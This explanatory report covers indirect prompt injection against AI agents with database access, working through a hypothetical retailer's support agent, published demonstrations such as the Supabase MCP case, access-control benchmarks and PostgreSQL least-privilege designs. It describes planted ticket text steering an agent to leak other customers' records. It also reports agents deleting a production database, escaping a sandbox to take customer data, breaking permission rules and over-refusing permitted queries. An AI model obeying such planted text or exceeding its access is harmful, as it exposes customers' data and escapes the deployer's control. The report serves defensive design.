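# Defences against indirect prompt injection in AI agents with database access, and who pays when customer records leak

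## How text stored in a database can redirect an AI agent

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An outsider places text in material the software will later read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a database row, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The consequences are most serious when the model is an agent, meaning it can call tools, such as a database query, and act on the results. To call a tool, the model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out, by running the query or sending the message.

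The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake et al. and Liu et al. with introducing and systematising the indirect form. It lists database records among the places where an attacker can leave text without access to the conversation between user and agent. A company's support database is an obvious place for this, because the public writes much of what goes into it.

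### One ticket through a retailer's support agent

Suppose a retailer has 200,000 customer records. One table holds customers' names, addresses and contact details, and another holds their orders. The retailer's AI support agent reads incoming tickets, queries both tables and drafts replies.

A customer uses a contact form to report that a parcel has not arrived. The form saves the message as a new row in a table of tickets, beside the date and the customer's account number. The database stores the text as a string of characters, whatever its content, so the message has no effect at this stage.

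A few minutes later, the agent picks up the ticket. Ordinary software assembles the prompt, the text the model receives, from the retailer's instructions, a description of the available tools, and the customer's message. The model first outputs a tool call to look up the order's status. The software runs that query and adds the rows it returns to the prompt. The model then uses this longer prompt to draft a reply with the expected delivery date.

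The software copies the customer's message into the same prompt as the retailer's instructions, so the model may treat a sentence in the ticket as an instruction. Its next tool call could then request other customers' rows, and the draft reply could include them. Query results carry the same risk, since a delivery note or a company-name field may contain text that an outsider typed months earlier. The resulting query would be well formed and would come from the agent's own valid account, so the database would run it unless its permissions blocked it.

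The customer supplies the personal data that may be disclosed. The retailer is the deployer, the company that runs the agent on its own customers' data. It may have bought the agent product or the database service from a platform vendor, and the language model comes from a model provider. The attacker is whoever planted the text, possibly someone with an ordinary customer account. Control is split among the companies. The deployer decides which tables the agent may query, the vendor's software may assemble the prompt, and the provider trained the model that processes it.

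### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an older attack on databases, and there is a good fix for it. Programs query most business databases in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, input that contains SQL can change what the query does. An attacker can use one badly written form field to copy or alter an entire database.

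Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately, as the placeholder's value. The database never interprets that value as part of the command. If someone types SQL into the retailer's contact form, the database stores it as the text of a ticket and doesn't run it.

The retailer should save tickets and look up orders this way, because it protects the database from the ticket's text. But that text comes out of storage unchanged, and the model still has to read it. A prompt has no equivalent of the gap. The model receives one stream of tokens, the short pieces of text it operates on, and predicts the next one. A label marking the start of customer text is also made of tokens. Training can make a model likely to respect the label, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

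The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known statement of this argument in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none of its own. He concludes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be.

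David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf. The retailer's agent fits the description well. An outsider cannot query the customer table, but the agent can, and the outsider can influence the agent through a ticket. In conventional software, a programmer can fix the fault, for example by having the deputy check whose authority each request rests on. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no such fix for one.

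A designer should therefore assume that the model will sometimes be confused, and should measure the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Protection should come mainly from deterministic safeguards, which are limits in ordinary software that hold whatever the model outputs. One such safeguard limits the agent's privileges according to whose text it is reading. Some risk will remain, and where a system's security cannot tolerate it, David C writes, the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs". For the retailer, that test might allow an agent that looks up one customer's order at a time, but rule out one that can query all 200,000 records and send e-mail without review.

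Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* overstated his argument when it reported him as saying that detection, training and marking are "doomed to failure". He recommends marking external text because it makes an attack harder. He warns only against lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can always reword, and products whose sellers claim to "stop" injection. Gavish (2026), writing from inside a large vendor in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly argues that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

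The "next token" argument explains why a model offers no guarantee. It doesn't show how often a particular model will fail, which only testing can establish, and it doesn't rule out building a safe system around an unsafe model. David C's historical comparison is perhaps more worrying. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of compromises to bring better defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications. Prompt injection has no equivalent to the complete fix that was already available for SQL injection in 2010.

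### Direct injection, indirect injection and plain error

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls a prompt injection direct when the user's own input changes the model's behaviour in an unintended way, and indirect when the text that changes it comes from an external source, such as a website or a file. Under these definitions, either kind can be accidental. For example, a customer who pastes a supplier's e-mail into a ticket could redirect the agent without meaning to.

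In customer support, someone who types an instruction into a live chat with an AI agent is attempting direct injection. If the same person submits the instruction through a contact form, and an agent working for the retailer's staff later reads the resulting ticket, the injection is indirect. The indirect route is often more dangerous because a chat session can be limited to the logged-in customer's record, whereas an agent that works through the whole ticket queue may have access to every customer's record.

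*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, notes that the attacker plants the content but cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. A support queue removes much of that uncertainty because the agent's job is to open every ticket.

Agents also do damage without an attacker. *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) reports that a coding agent on a routine task deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a software company serving the automotive trade, in a single call. At Meta, an engineer followed flawed advice from an agent, and employees gained access to sensitive user data they were not authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*.

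The clearest figures come from a case in Singapore in which the AI tool only wrote code. An employee of the food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang asked it for a program to send marketing e-mails in batches, but didn't specify that recipients' addresses should stay hidden. As Chee reported in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (2026), the program showed each customer the other addresses in a batch of 1,000, exposing more than 95,000 in all. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's regulator, attributed the breach to human error and weak testing.

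A filter for planted instructions would not have prevented any of these incidents. Narrower permissions might have saved the PocketOS database, and a second person reading a test e-mail would probably have caught the Singapore mistake. Such controls work against both attacks and mistakes, which is a good reason for the retailer to put them first.

### The public record of real losses

Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) recounts how the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on tools vulnerable to prompt injection, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Two demonstrations are close to the retailer's situation. One targeted an agent connected to a database on the hosting service Supabase. The other targeted Salesforce's Agentforce agents, whose weaknesses exposed customer-relationship data,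 according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). These demonstrations show that the attack is possible in products on sale, but not that a criminal has used it.

Incident databases can blur that difference. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classes flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and in Agentforce as an incident and says they were "exploited in practice". The entry has an AI-generated summary and is weak evidence of a theft. The title of a later OECD entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), suggests a leak, but its text describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Varonis found and Microsoft patched.

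Planted instructions are already common on the web, though most are crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections, some of which targeted customer-support agents. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, using a page-summarising task, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rate came from smaller models reading plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

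Those rates are a poor guide to what the retailer faces. Site operators themselves wrote about four fifths of the injections in the main web sample, often to deter or identify bots. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users posting comments or similar content on someone else's site, the nearest parallel to a support ticket. Attackers also succeed much more often when they design text for a particular agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites benchmarks in which more than 60% of test attacks made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

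Google published a similar scan in April 2026 and found mostly pranks and attempts to influence search results or keep AI systems away. A few injections aimed to steal data, but these were fairly unsophisticated. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media and could not cover private systems such as ticket queues.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the e-mail security company, describes criminals on closed forums advertising tools that put injections into e-mails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and adds that most reporting on the subject still comes from research and speculation. Its researchers suspect that criminals have had little reason to change methods because deceiving people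 works so well. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, documented an example from actual use, a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past automated advertisement review.

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was found to have answered some requests with text telling AI agents to hand over details of the user's computer and the agents' own operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. But the text came from a supplier's own systems over a properly certified connection, so deployers cannot treat a tool's output as safe just because they know who sent it.

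A limited search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case in which indirect prompt injection caused a company's agent to disclose customer records. In the closest confirmed or reported breaches, the agent was the intruder. WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, said that a security-testing agent that had escaped its isolated environment took customer records in October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data*, 2026). Spain's data protection agency is investigating a report that an AI agent logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data (Townsend, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, 2026).

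In a decision on one SQL injection case, PDPC (2025) recorded at least 1,370 injection attempts against a company's sales application and the export of at least 371.3 megabytes, with the personal data of about 689,000 people at risk. Nobody has published a comparable account of a confirmed loss from indirect prompt injection. Such attacks may be rare so far, but they would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a misled agent uses a valid account and runs queries that look much like its normal work. A company that kept no record of what the model read might find the leak without learning its cause.

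## Listing what the agent reads, what it can reach and where it can send data

Before choosing any defence, the retailer should make three lists: the sources its agent reads that outsiders can write to, the confidential data the agent can query, and the routes by which data can leave. This requires little knowledge of language models. The lists come first because an attacker can use a planted instruction to steal customer records only if each list has at least one entry.

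OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar exercise. It defines the "reachable surface" as the data, systems, actions and destinations available to an agent, and the "effective blast radius" as the harm that remains possible once controls are in force. For customer data, a convenient measure of that harm is the number of records within reach, meaning those the agent could read in one session if an attacker had completely misled it. The retailer's count starts at 200,000, because its agent's account can query the whole customer table.

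### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. Besides e-mail, data can leave when the agent's software loads an image from a web address or shows a link for someone to click.

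Willison advises people who connect tools to an agent to avoid the combination. Like David C, he distrusts products sold as a way to stop injection, even those said to catch 95% of attacks. He also listed more than a dozen products in which the weakness had appeared, and noted that vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave. That suggests the outbound route is the easiest condition to remove, at least for a vendor that controls the whole product.

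Under the design rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. A session is a stretch of work that shares one context window, the text the model can draw on at one time. If a task needs all three in the same session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

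Meta gives the example of an e-mail assistant that an attacker could misuse to forward a user's private messages. The designer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or keep it away from real mailboxes. Alternatively, the assistant could read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm than Willison's test. Suppose the retailer's agent could change the delivery address on an order but had no way to send data to an outsider. It would not meet all three of Willison's conditions, which describe data theft. It would still fail Meta's rule, because changing an order counts as changing state, and a planted instruction could redirect someone's parcel.

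The rule is also more flexible because it lets an agent's access change during a session. Meta allows a session to start on the open web without private data and then switch to internal systems, provided the agent loses its ability to communicate at the switch. The agent can't regain it later in the session because the untrusted text is still in the context window.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the extension to state changes but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private data category also covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without such access can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta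 then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on what a designer considers sensitive. An agent that reads product reviews and posts public answers touches no customer records, but if misled, it could send shoppers to a fraudulent site. The retailer should therefore count its public pages as a sensitive system.

Meta's exception for supervised agents is harder to rely on. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers who were approving a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Support staff may do better, since reading a letter to a customer is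 a different job from approving commands. Still, the retailer should not treat a column as empty just because a person approves the agent's actions.

The same post contains the best evidence that models may need these rules less as they improve. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. The tests covered coding tools, not support queues, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He was also struck by how good the newest models are at getting through firewalls when they treat the source of an instruction as trusted. In response, he looked harder for ways to run agents without access to harmful tools or data.

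### How one Supabase connection met all three conditions

The Supabase demonstration of 2025 shows how easily a designer can miss the combination. Supabase offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and databases. The security team at General Analysis built a scenario in which a developer used that server to connect Cursor, a coding assistant, to a company's database, and asked Cursor for the latest support tickets.

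That single connection was enough for an attack because it delivered messages written by customers, could read private tables, including one that held credentials for other services, and could add rows to the ticket thread, where the customer would see them. Most attacks of this type depend on a user combining several MCP servers, as Willison observed in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, but here the developer had installed only one.

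The database also had row-level security, a rule that decides which rows each account or user can see. General Analysis reported that the assistant's account bypassed it. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but accepted that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. These statements are compatible because row-level security was switched on but the agent's account was exempt from it.

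Supabase said it knew of no reports of customers suffering data leaks through MCP. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, and had also tried classifiers, which are models that sort text into safe and dangerous. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." It recommended that developers use a test database, or data with the personal details disguised. It also planned a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour, and access tokens with narrower permissions.

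In the meantime, Supabase offered three settings. Read-only mode prevents the agent from changing the database, project scoping confines it to one project, and feature groups limit which tools it receives. Supabase recommends the first two by default and includes them in the connection addresses in its dashboard. But the address in its installation instructions omits both, and without project scoping the server can reach every project in the organisation.

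According to Willison, read-only mode removes one of the three conditions, because the agent can no longer write stolen data where the attacker will see it. But he still saw "enormous risk" in a read-only connection. He didn't explain why, but the reason follows from his warning about combining tools. If the same assistant can also fetch web pages or send messages, data read from the database can leave through those tools. The three-condition test therefore applies to all the agent's tools together, since read-only mode restricts only the database connection.

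Supabase now hosts an MCP server itself but still tells developers not to connect it to production. It also tells them not to give the server to customers, because the server acts with the developer's permissions. This is sound advice for a development tool, but the retailer can follow only part of it, because its support agent needs access to live orders to tell customers where their parcels are. The retailer therefore needs a connection built for that job, with far less access than a developer's.

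### The retailer's inventory

Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing company data, applies Meta's rule to database agents. For the first column, it suggests asking whether an outsider could have influenced any part of the data. Answering that often means tracing a field back to where its text was first typed. The retailer's inventory below has a row for each place the agent reads or writes, because one place can meet more than one of the rule's conditions.

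| Place | Text from outsiders | Confidential data | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket thread | Messages, subject lines, attachments and their file names | Other customers' complaints and contact details | Any reply or status note the customer can see |
| Customer table | Names, addresses and company names typed at sign-up | Contact details of 200,000 people | None if the agent can only read |
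| Order table | Delivery notes and gift messages | Purchases and delivery addresses | None if the agent can only read |
| Product reviews | Review text and reviewers' display names | Little | Public answers, if the agent can post them |
| Staff notes | Passages copied from customers' e-mails | Comments on refunds and disputes | None directly |
| The agent's own notes | Summaries that may repeat a ticket's wording | Facts from earlier cases | Later replies that draw on them |
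| Draft reply | Text quoted from the ticket | Whatever the agent has included | The e-mail itself, and any links or images in it |

Names and addresses are easy to miss because they look like structured data. The database may check a postcode's format, but a name field usually accepts any text that fits. Staff notes are worse because the record lists an employee as the author even when the text came from a customer's e-mail.

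The agent's own notes can carry an outsider's text between sessions or between agents. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, found such a path in a simulated accounts department run by five agents. Only one agent could read suppliers' e-mail, but text from an e-mail could still reach the agents that approved and made payments, because they read a shared ledger in which another agent wrote notes. If the retailer's agent saves a summary of each case, it should label that summary as outsiders' text, however official it looks.

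The last row matters even though the agent only drafts messages. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening one could leak data because the messages could include images from external sites. A retailer whose staff review drafts in a browser has the same problem if the page loads images automatically, since the data would leak before anyone pressed "send".

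Databricks recommends recording what an agent could do with its tools under an attacker's influence, as well as what the designer intended. For example, a courier-tracking tool meant to fetch delivery dates can also send data out if the model can choose the web address it requests. The courier's page is also another source of outside text.

The inventory goes out of date whenever a supplier changes its product. OpenAI warns that a connector with read-only access today may be able to write data or send it to a new destination after an update. It advises companies to keep any new function switched off until its owner has reviewed it, and to test tools both individually and together. The retailer should name one person to repeat the inventory after each product change.

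### Removing a condition, splitting the agent or not deploying it

The retailer's agent has entries in all three columns, so it fails both tests. Databricks argues that most agents need some private data, some outside text and some power to act, so it advises companies to harden all three instead of trying to remove one. Databricks sells the hardening tools, but it has a point, because a support agent missing any one of the three is much less useful. Willison argues that only removing one of the three reliably prevents the theft. The retailer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for that assurance.

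Removing outsiders' text would limit the agent the most. Customers would choose an order number and a type of problem from a form, and the agent would read nothing they had written. That would work for "where is my parcel?" but not for a complaint about a damaged sofa and a rude driver. The retailer would also have to keep reviews, delivery notes and customers' names out of the prompt.

Without private data, the agent could explain the returns policy but not look up an order, so staff would have to add the details to every reply. A more attractive option is to limit each session to the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, which cuts the records within reach from 200,000 to one. An attacker could then steal little beyond their own data. The database or the application has to enforce this limit, and it works only if the retailer knows who really sent the ticket.

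Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove without making an agent far less useful. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) proposes a fixed rule that an agent with permission to read a database may not also send external e-mail or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the software withholds the permission to communicate. Noyan has published a set of 600 invented office tasks for testing the design, but no results on how well it works.

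Under such a rule, the retailer's agent would never send a reply itself. Staff would check each draft, which takes time and risks the careless approval that Anthropic measured. Meta's alternative of sending only to trusted recipients would not help, because the person who wrote the ticket is both the proper recipient and the possible attacker. OpenAI also points out that an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has already read sensitive records by the time someone approves the outgoing message, and those records could still leave by another permitted path. The retailer should therefore limit what the agent can read as well.

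Splitting the agent in two keeps more of its functions, but only if the parts are properly separated. In Alhindi's test of an accounts department, each agent satisfied the Rule of Two, but the team as a whole broke it. Alhindi e-mailed the team a hidden request to change a supplier's bank details. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the agent changed the details. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the wrong details remained on file for the next payment.

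Alhindi then replaced the e-mail-reading agent with a conventional program that extracted four fields from each invoice, such as the order number and the total. In 40 further runs, none of the hidden text reached an agent and no account changed. The experiment used one attack e-mail and one small, older model, so the rate of 7 in 40 has little bearing on other systems. The design lesson applies more widely, because a model cannot follow text it never receives.

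A support desk cannot copy this repair completely, because a customer's explanation that a neighbour accepted the parcel and then moved house won't fit into four fields as an invoice does. Where a team needs the full text, Alhindi recommends removing private data or the power to act from the agents that the text can reach, or cutting the links that carry the text to them. The retailer might have one agent read the ticket and choose a category, and another look up the order without seeing the customer's words. The replies would be more generic, and unusual cases would go to staff.

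*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a similar drawback in its own design. A session that has combined untrusted input with private data can no longer write anything public. Legitimate work that needs to write publicly must either wait for the owner to approve an exception or go through a trusted step that cleans the material for a separate session, and someone has to build and maintain that step.

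Under David C's test, applied earlier, the retailer should not deploy the agent that could search every record and send e-mail without review. Staff would keep answering tickets themselves, and customers would wait longer than they would with the agent. The retailer can still use an agent to look for patterns in old complaints, provided it works on a copy of the data without personal details and has no outside connection.

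## Setting database permissions that the agent cannot change

The retailer can limit its agent to one customer record instead of 200,000, but only if something other than the model enforces the limit. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task needs. A company can set such a limit in the model's instructions, in the tools the agent calls, or in the database itself.

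A retailer may want its agent to look up only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. If it puts this rule in the prompt, the model has to apply it each time it writes a query. If it puts the rule in the tool layer, the retailer's software gives the model an order-lookup function and fills in the customer's number itself. If it puts the rule in the database, the agent's account has no right to read other customers' rows, so a query for them returns nothing, however it is worded.

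### How often models break rules in their instructions

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tested models that turn plain-language questions into SQL queries. Role-based access control gives people permissions according to their job role, such as sales analyst. The researchers took three existing sets of database questions and had a language model invent plausible roles, which human reviewers checked. Each prompt contained a question, a role and a list of what that role could read or change. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. Nobody tried to mislead the models, so none of their errors resulted from an attack.

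The main benchmark's 21,502 question-role pairs test permissions for tables, columns and operations, but not for rows. A separate study tests row permissions with 298 question-role pairs from five databases. Row permissions are closer to the retailer's problem, because all customers' orders sit in the same columns of the same table. In each of the study's five trials, the researchers paired every question with a randomly chosen role.

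| Model | Violations | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 50.3% | 0.9% |

A violation is a query that breaks the role's rules, and an over-refusal is a refusal to answer a question the role was permitted to ask. Both rates are shares of all the questions, including forbidden ones, so the over-refusal rate understates how often models refused permitted questions. The study's combined accuracy score implies that only about a third of the questions were permitted, which means GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than a quarter of those. DeepSeek-Coder hardly ever refused a permitted question, but it broke the rules on about three quarters of the forbidden ones.

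For the retailer, a violation could put a stranger's address in a draft reply, while an over-refusal sends a routine ticket back to staff. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make both mistakes less often. But a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker, who can keep rewording a ticket until the model fails.

Models also did worse on more complicated databases. In the column-level tests, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 2.6% on the simplest set of questions to 17.8% on one meant to resemble a company's working systems. Violations became more common across the tested models as queries combined more tables.

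Fei and Yang tried several remedies. They removed forbidden columns from the description of the database. This helped some models, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It guessed at the missing columns, or answered from permitted ones when it should have refused. Extra training cut one small model's violation rate from about 50% to 6% on familiar material, but its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 20%. Worked examples in the prompt gave no consistent benefit.

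A second model can check the first one's query before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with older models. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini caught 71% of the requests it should have refused when working alone, and 86% with a checking step. Longer and more complex policies made every system tested less reliable.

Fei and Yang want the database, not a model, to keep enforcing permissions. Their benchmark measures how often the model writes a query that the database will accept. This matters to a deployer because a model that ignores the rules is safe behind a strict database, but many of its queries will fail and staff will have to finish the work.

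### Constrained decoding as a stronger model-side control

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes the strongest model-side alternative to database permissions. A language model scores every possible next token before one is chosen. The paper's software follows the query as the model writes it and identifies where the next column name will go. There, it sets the score of each forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model cannot produce that name. If no permitted column remains, the software refuses the request.

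The method can also make a column public, hide it completely, allow it only in query conditions, or allow it only inside a count, sum or average. With the last option, an analyst could ask for the average salary in a department but not for one person's salary.

Constrained decoding produced no query that broke the column policy in tests with three openly available models and three sets of questions. With instructions alone, 31% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs and 20% of Claude Opus 4.5's broke the policy on one set. On that set, the smaller Qwen model with constrained decoding wrote a permitted query that ran without error for 88.7% of questions, and the method used at most 10% more tokens than plain prompting.

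A query that runs can still be wrong. The largest model that Miyamoto and colleagues tested with the method returned the expected result for 48.2% of the answerable questions on the same set, and for 18.2% on a harder one. The guarantee covers only fairly simple SQL. It also applies to one query at a time, so it does not stop someone from combining the answers to several permitted queries. The method requires access to the model's token scores, so they could not apply it to the Claude models.

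The guarantee is strong because it comes from ordinary software around the model, but it protects only queries written through that software. If the retailer's agent has a second tool that uses the same database account, that tool can still read every column the account can.

### Limits in the tool layer

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* describes a case similar to the retailer's. A chat agent has permission to read a whole table of orders, but each customer should see only their own. If the agent's tool accepts any SQL query, a malicious user can trick it into returning other people's orders, and Google Cloud warns that instructions to the agent are typically not enough to prevent this. It recommends a narrower tool that looks up an active order and gets the customer's identity from a source the agent cannot control.

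To answer "where is my parcel?", the retailer needs little more than a fixed query. The model calls a function to get the order's status, and the application adds the customer's number and runs the query, so the model never writes SQL. The disadvantage is that a programmer has to foresee each kind of question and write a function for it.

Access control at this layer limits what a misled agent can do, but it does not prevent the injection itself. *AC4A* (2026), which presents a permission system for agents' tools, compares the problem to phishing, which access control alone cannot prevent either.

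The limit also depends on the database account behind the tool. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. The setup instructions for 81.5% of them called for more authority than the servers' code appeared to need. Instructions for 47 servers called for full administrative rights, although 31 of those servers contained only commands to read or add rows. One server's instructions recommended an account with unlimited privileges, although its code only read three tables describing the database. The researchers also found working passwords or other credentials in the published files of 18.1% of the projects.

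The survey compares instructions with code, so it does not show what rights deployers granted. Still, many people follow setup instructions as written. A retailer that did so could have a carefully limited tool that connects through a database account able to delete the customer table. Any fault in the tool would then expose everything the account can reach.

Ma and colleagues propose a check on the computer where the tool server runs. It identifies which program sent a query, classifies the query as reading, writing or administration, and blocks any query above that program's assigned level. In tests it added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. This would help a company that can't easily replace a shared account. But if the retailer's agent were limited to reading, it could still copy all 200,000 rows of the customer table, though it couldn't delete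 the table. The researchers leave it to the database to restrict which tables and rows a program can access.

### Building the agent's account

The retailer should first give the agent its own database account. Google Cloud, which holds customers responsible for configuring their agents securely, recommends a dedicated account for each agent and warns against reusing one with broad permissions. If the agent and the website share an account, the database cannot apply different rules to each.

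Varun Carlay, a security specialist who has reviewed AI assistants for public agencies, considers the shared account the deepest design flaw he keeps finding. In *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, he recalls running two queries side by side from one agency's assistant. Both succeeded, and neither showed which employee had asked. The database treated all the agency's staff as one user, although the agency believed they had different permissions.

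The new account should have no right to change data. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can mark a session as read-only or make read-only the account's default, but a later command in the same session can usually reverse either setting. A session cannot use a right its account does not have, so the retailer should grant the account only the right to read, and check that it does not inherit other rights from a group. The retailer should also check which stored functions the account can run, because some run with their owner's permissions and can change data even when a read query calls them.

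The agent's draft replies still have to be saved. Google Cloud suggests separate accounts for reading sensitive data and for routine writing. The retailer's application could save each draft through an account that can only add rows to a drafts table.

Read-only rights protect the data from damage but not from disclosure, as the Supabase case showed. The retailer can next use column grants to limit the account to certain columns, such as an order's status and expected delivery date, and leave out telephone numbers and dates of birth. A query that includes a column outside the grant fails with an error.

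Masking keeps the column visible but disguises its contents, for example by showing only the last digits of a card number. Carlay gives the example of a benefits worker who needs a case summary but not the social security numbers stored beside it. Masking suits a column that the agent needs only in part, but Fei and Yang note that silently altered results are hard to debug. An agent might copy a masked address into a letter without any error to warn staff.

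Neither method prevents someone from inferring hidden data. Fei and Yang point out that a person who cannot see a salary column may work out the figure from hourly pay and hours worked. The retailer should look for similar pairs, such as a hidden home address and a visible delivery address. Even with column limits, the agent can still read something about all 200,000 customers.

Row-level security reduces the number of rows an account can read. The administrator attaches a condition to the order table, and the database applies that condition to every query from the accounts it covers. A query for all orders then returns only the permitted ones. Carlay recommends this control first because forbidden rows never enter the results, so no later filter has to catch them.

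There are two common mistakes in setting up row-level security. The first is to give the agent an account that is exempt from the rules, such as an administrator's or, by default in PostgreSQL, the table owner's. The second is to let the agent change which customer's rows the rule allows. Many applications store the customer's number in a session setting, and the rule compares each row with it. An agent that can run any SQL may be able to change that setting to a different customer's number.

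### A view that returns one customer's rows

A parameterised secure view deals with the problem of the changeable setting. A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. This kind has a gap in it for a user's identity, which the application fills, and it returns only the rows tied to that identity. Google Cloud offers such views in two of its PostgreSQL services, AlloyDB and Cloud SQL. Adapted to the retailer, the example in Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* would look like this:

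```sql
CREATE VIEW support.customer_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT order_id, status, expected_delivery
FROM shop.orders
WHERE customer_id = $@app_customer_id;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON support.customer_orders TO support_agent;
REVOKE ALL PRIVILEGES ON shop.orders FROM support_agent;
```

The first statement creates a view with three columns of the order table. Its last line keeps only the rows whose customer number matches the value the application supplies. The "security_barrier" option makes the database apply that condition before it passes any row to a function in the agent's query, because such a function could otherwise reveal rows the view should hide. The remaining statements let the agent's account read the view and remove its access to the underlying table, so the agent can't bypass the view by querying the table directly.

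When a ticket arrives, the model may write any read query against the view. The application sends the database the text of that query and, as a separate value, the customer's number, which the query cannot alter. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection in a similar way, by separating the programmer's command from a value supplied by an outsider, but here the untrusted part is the command rather than the value.

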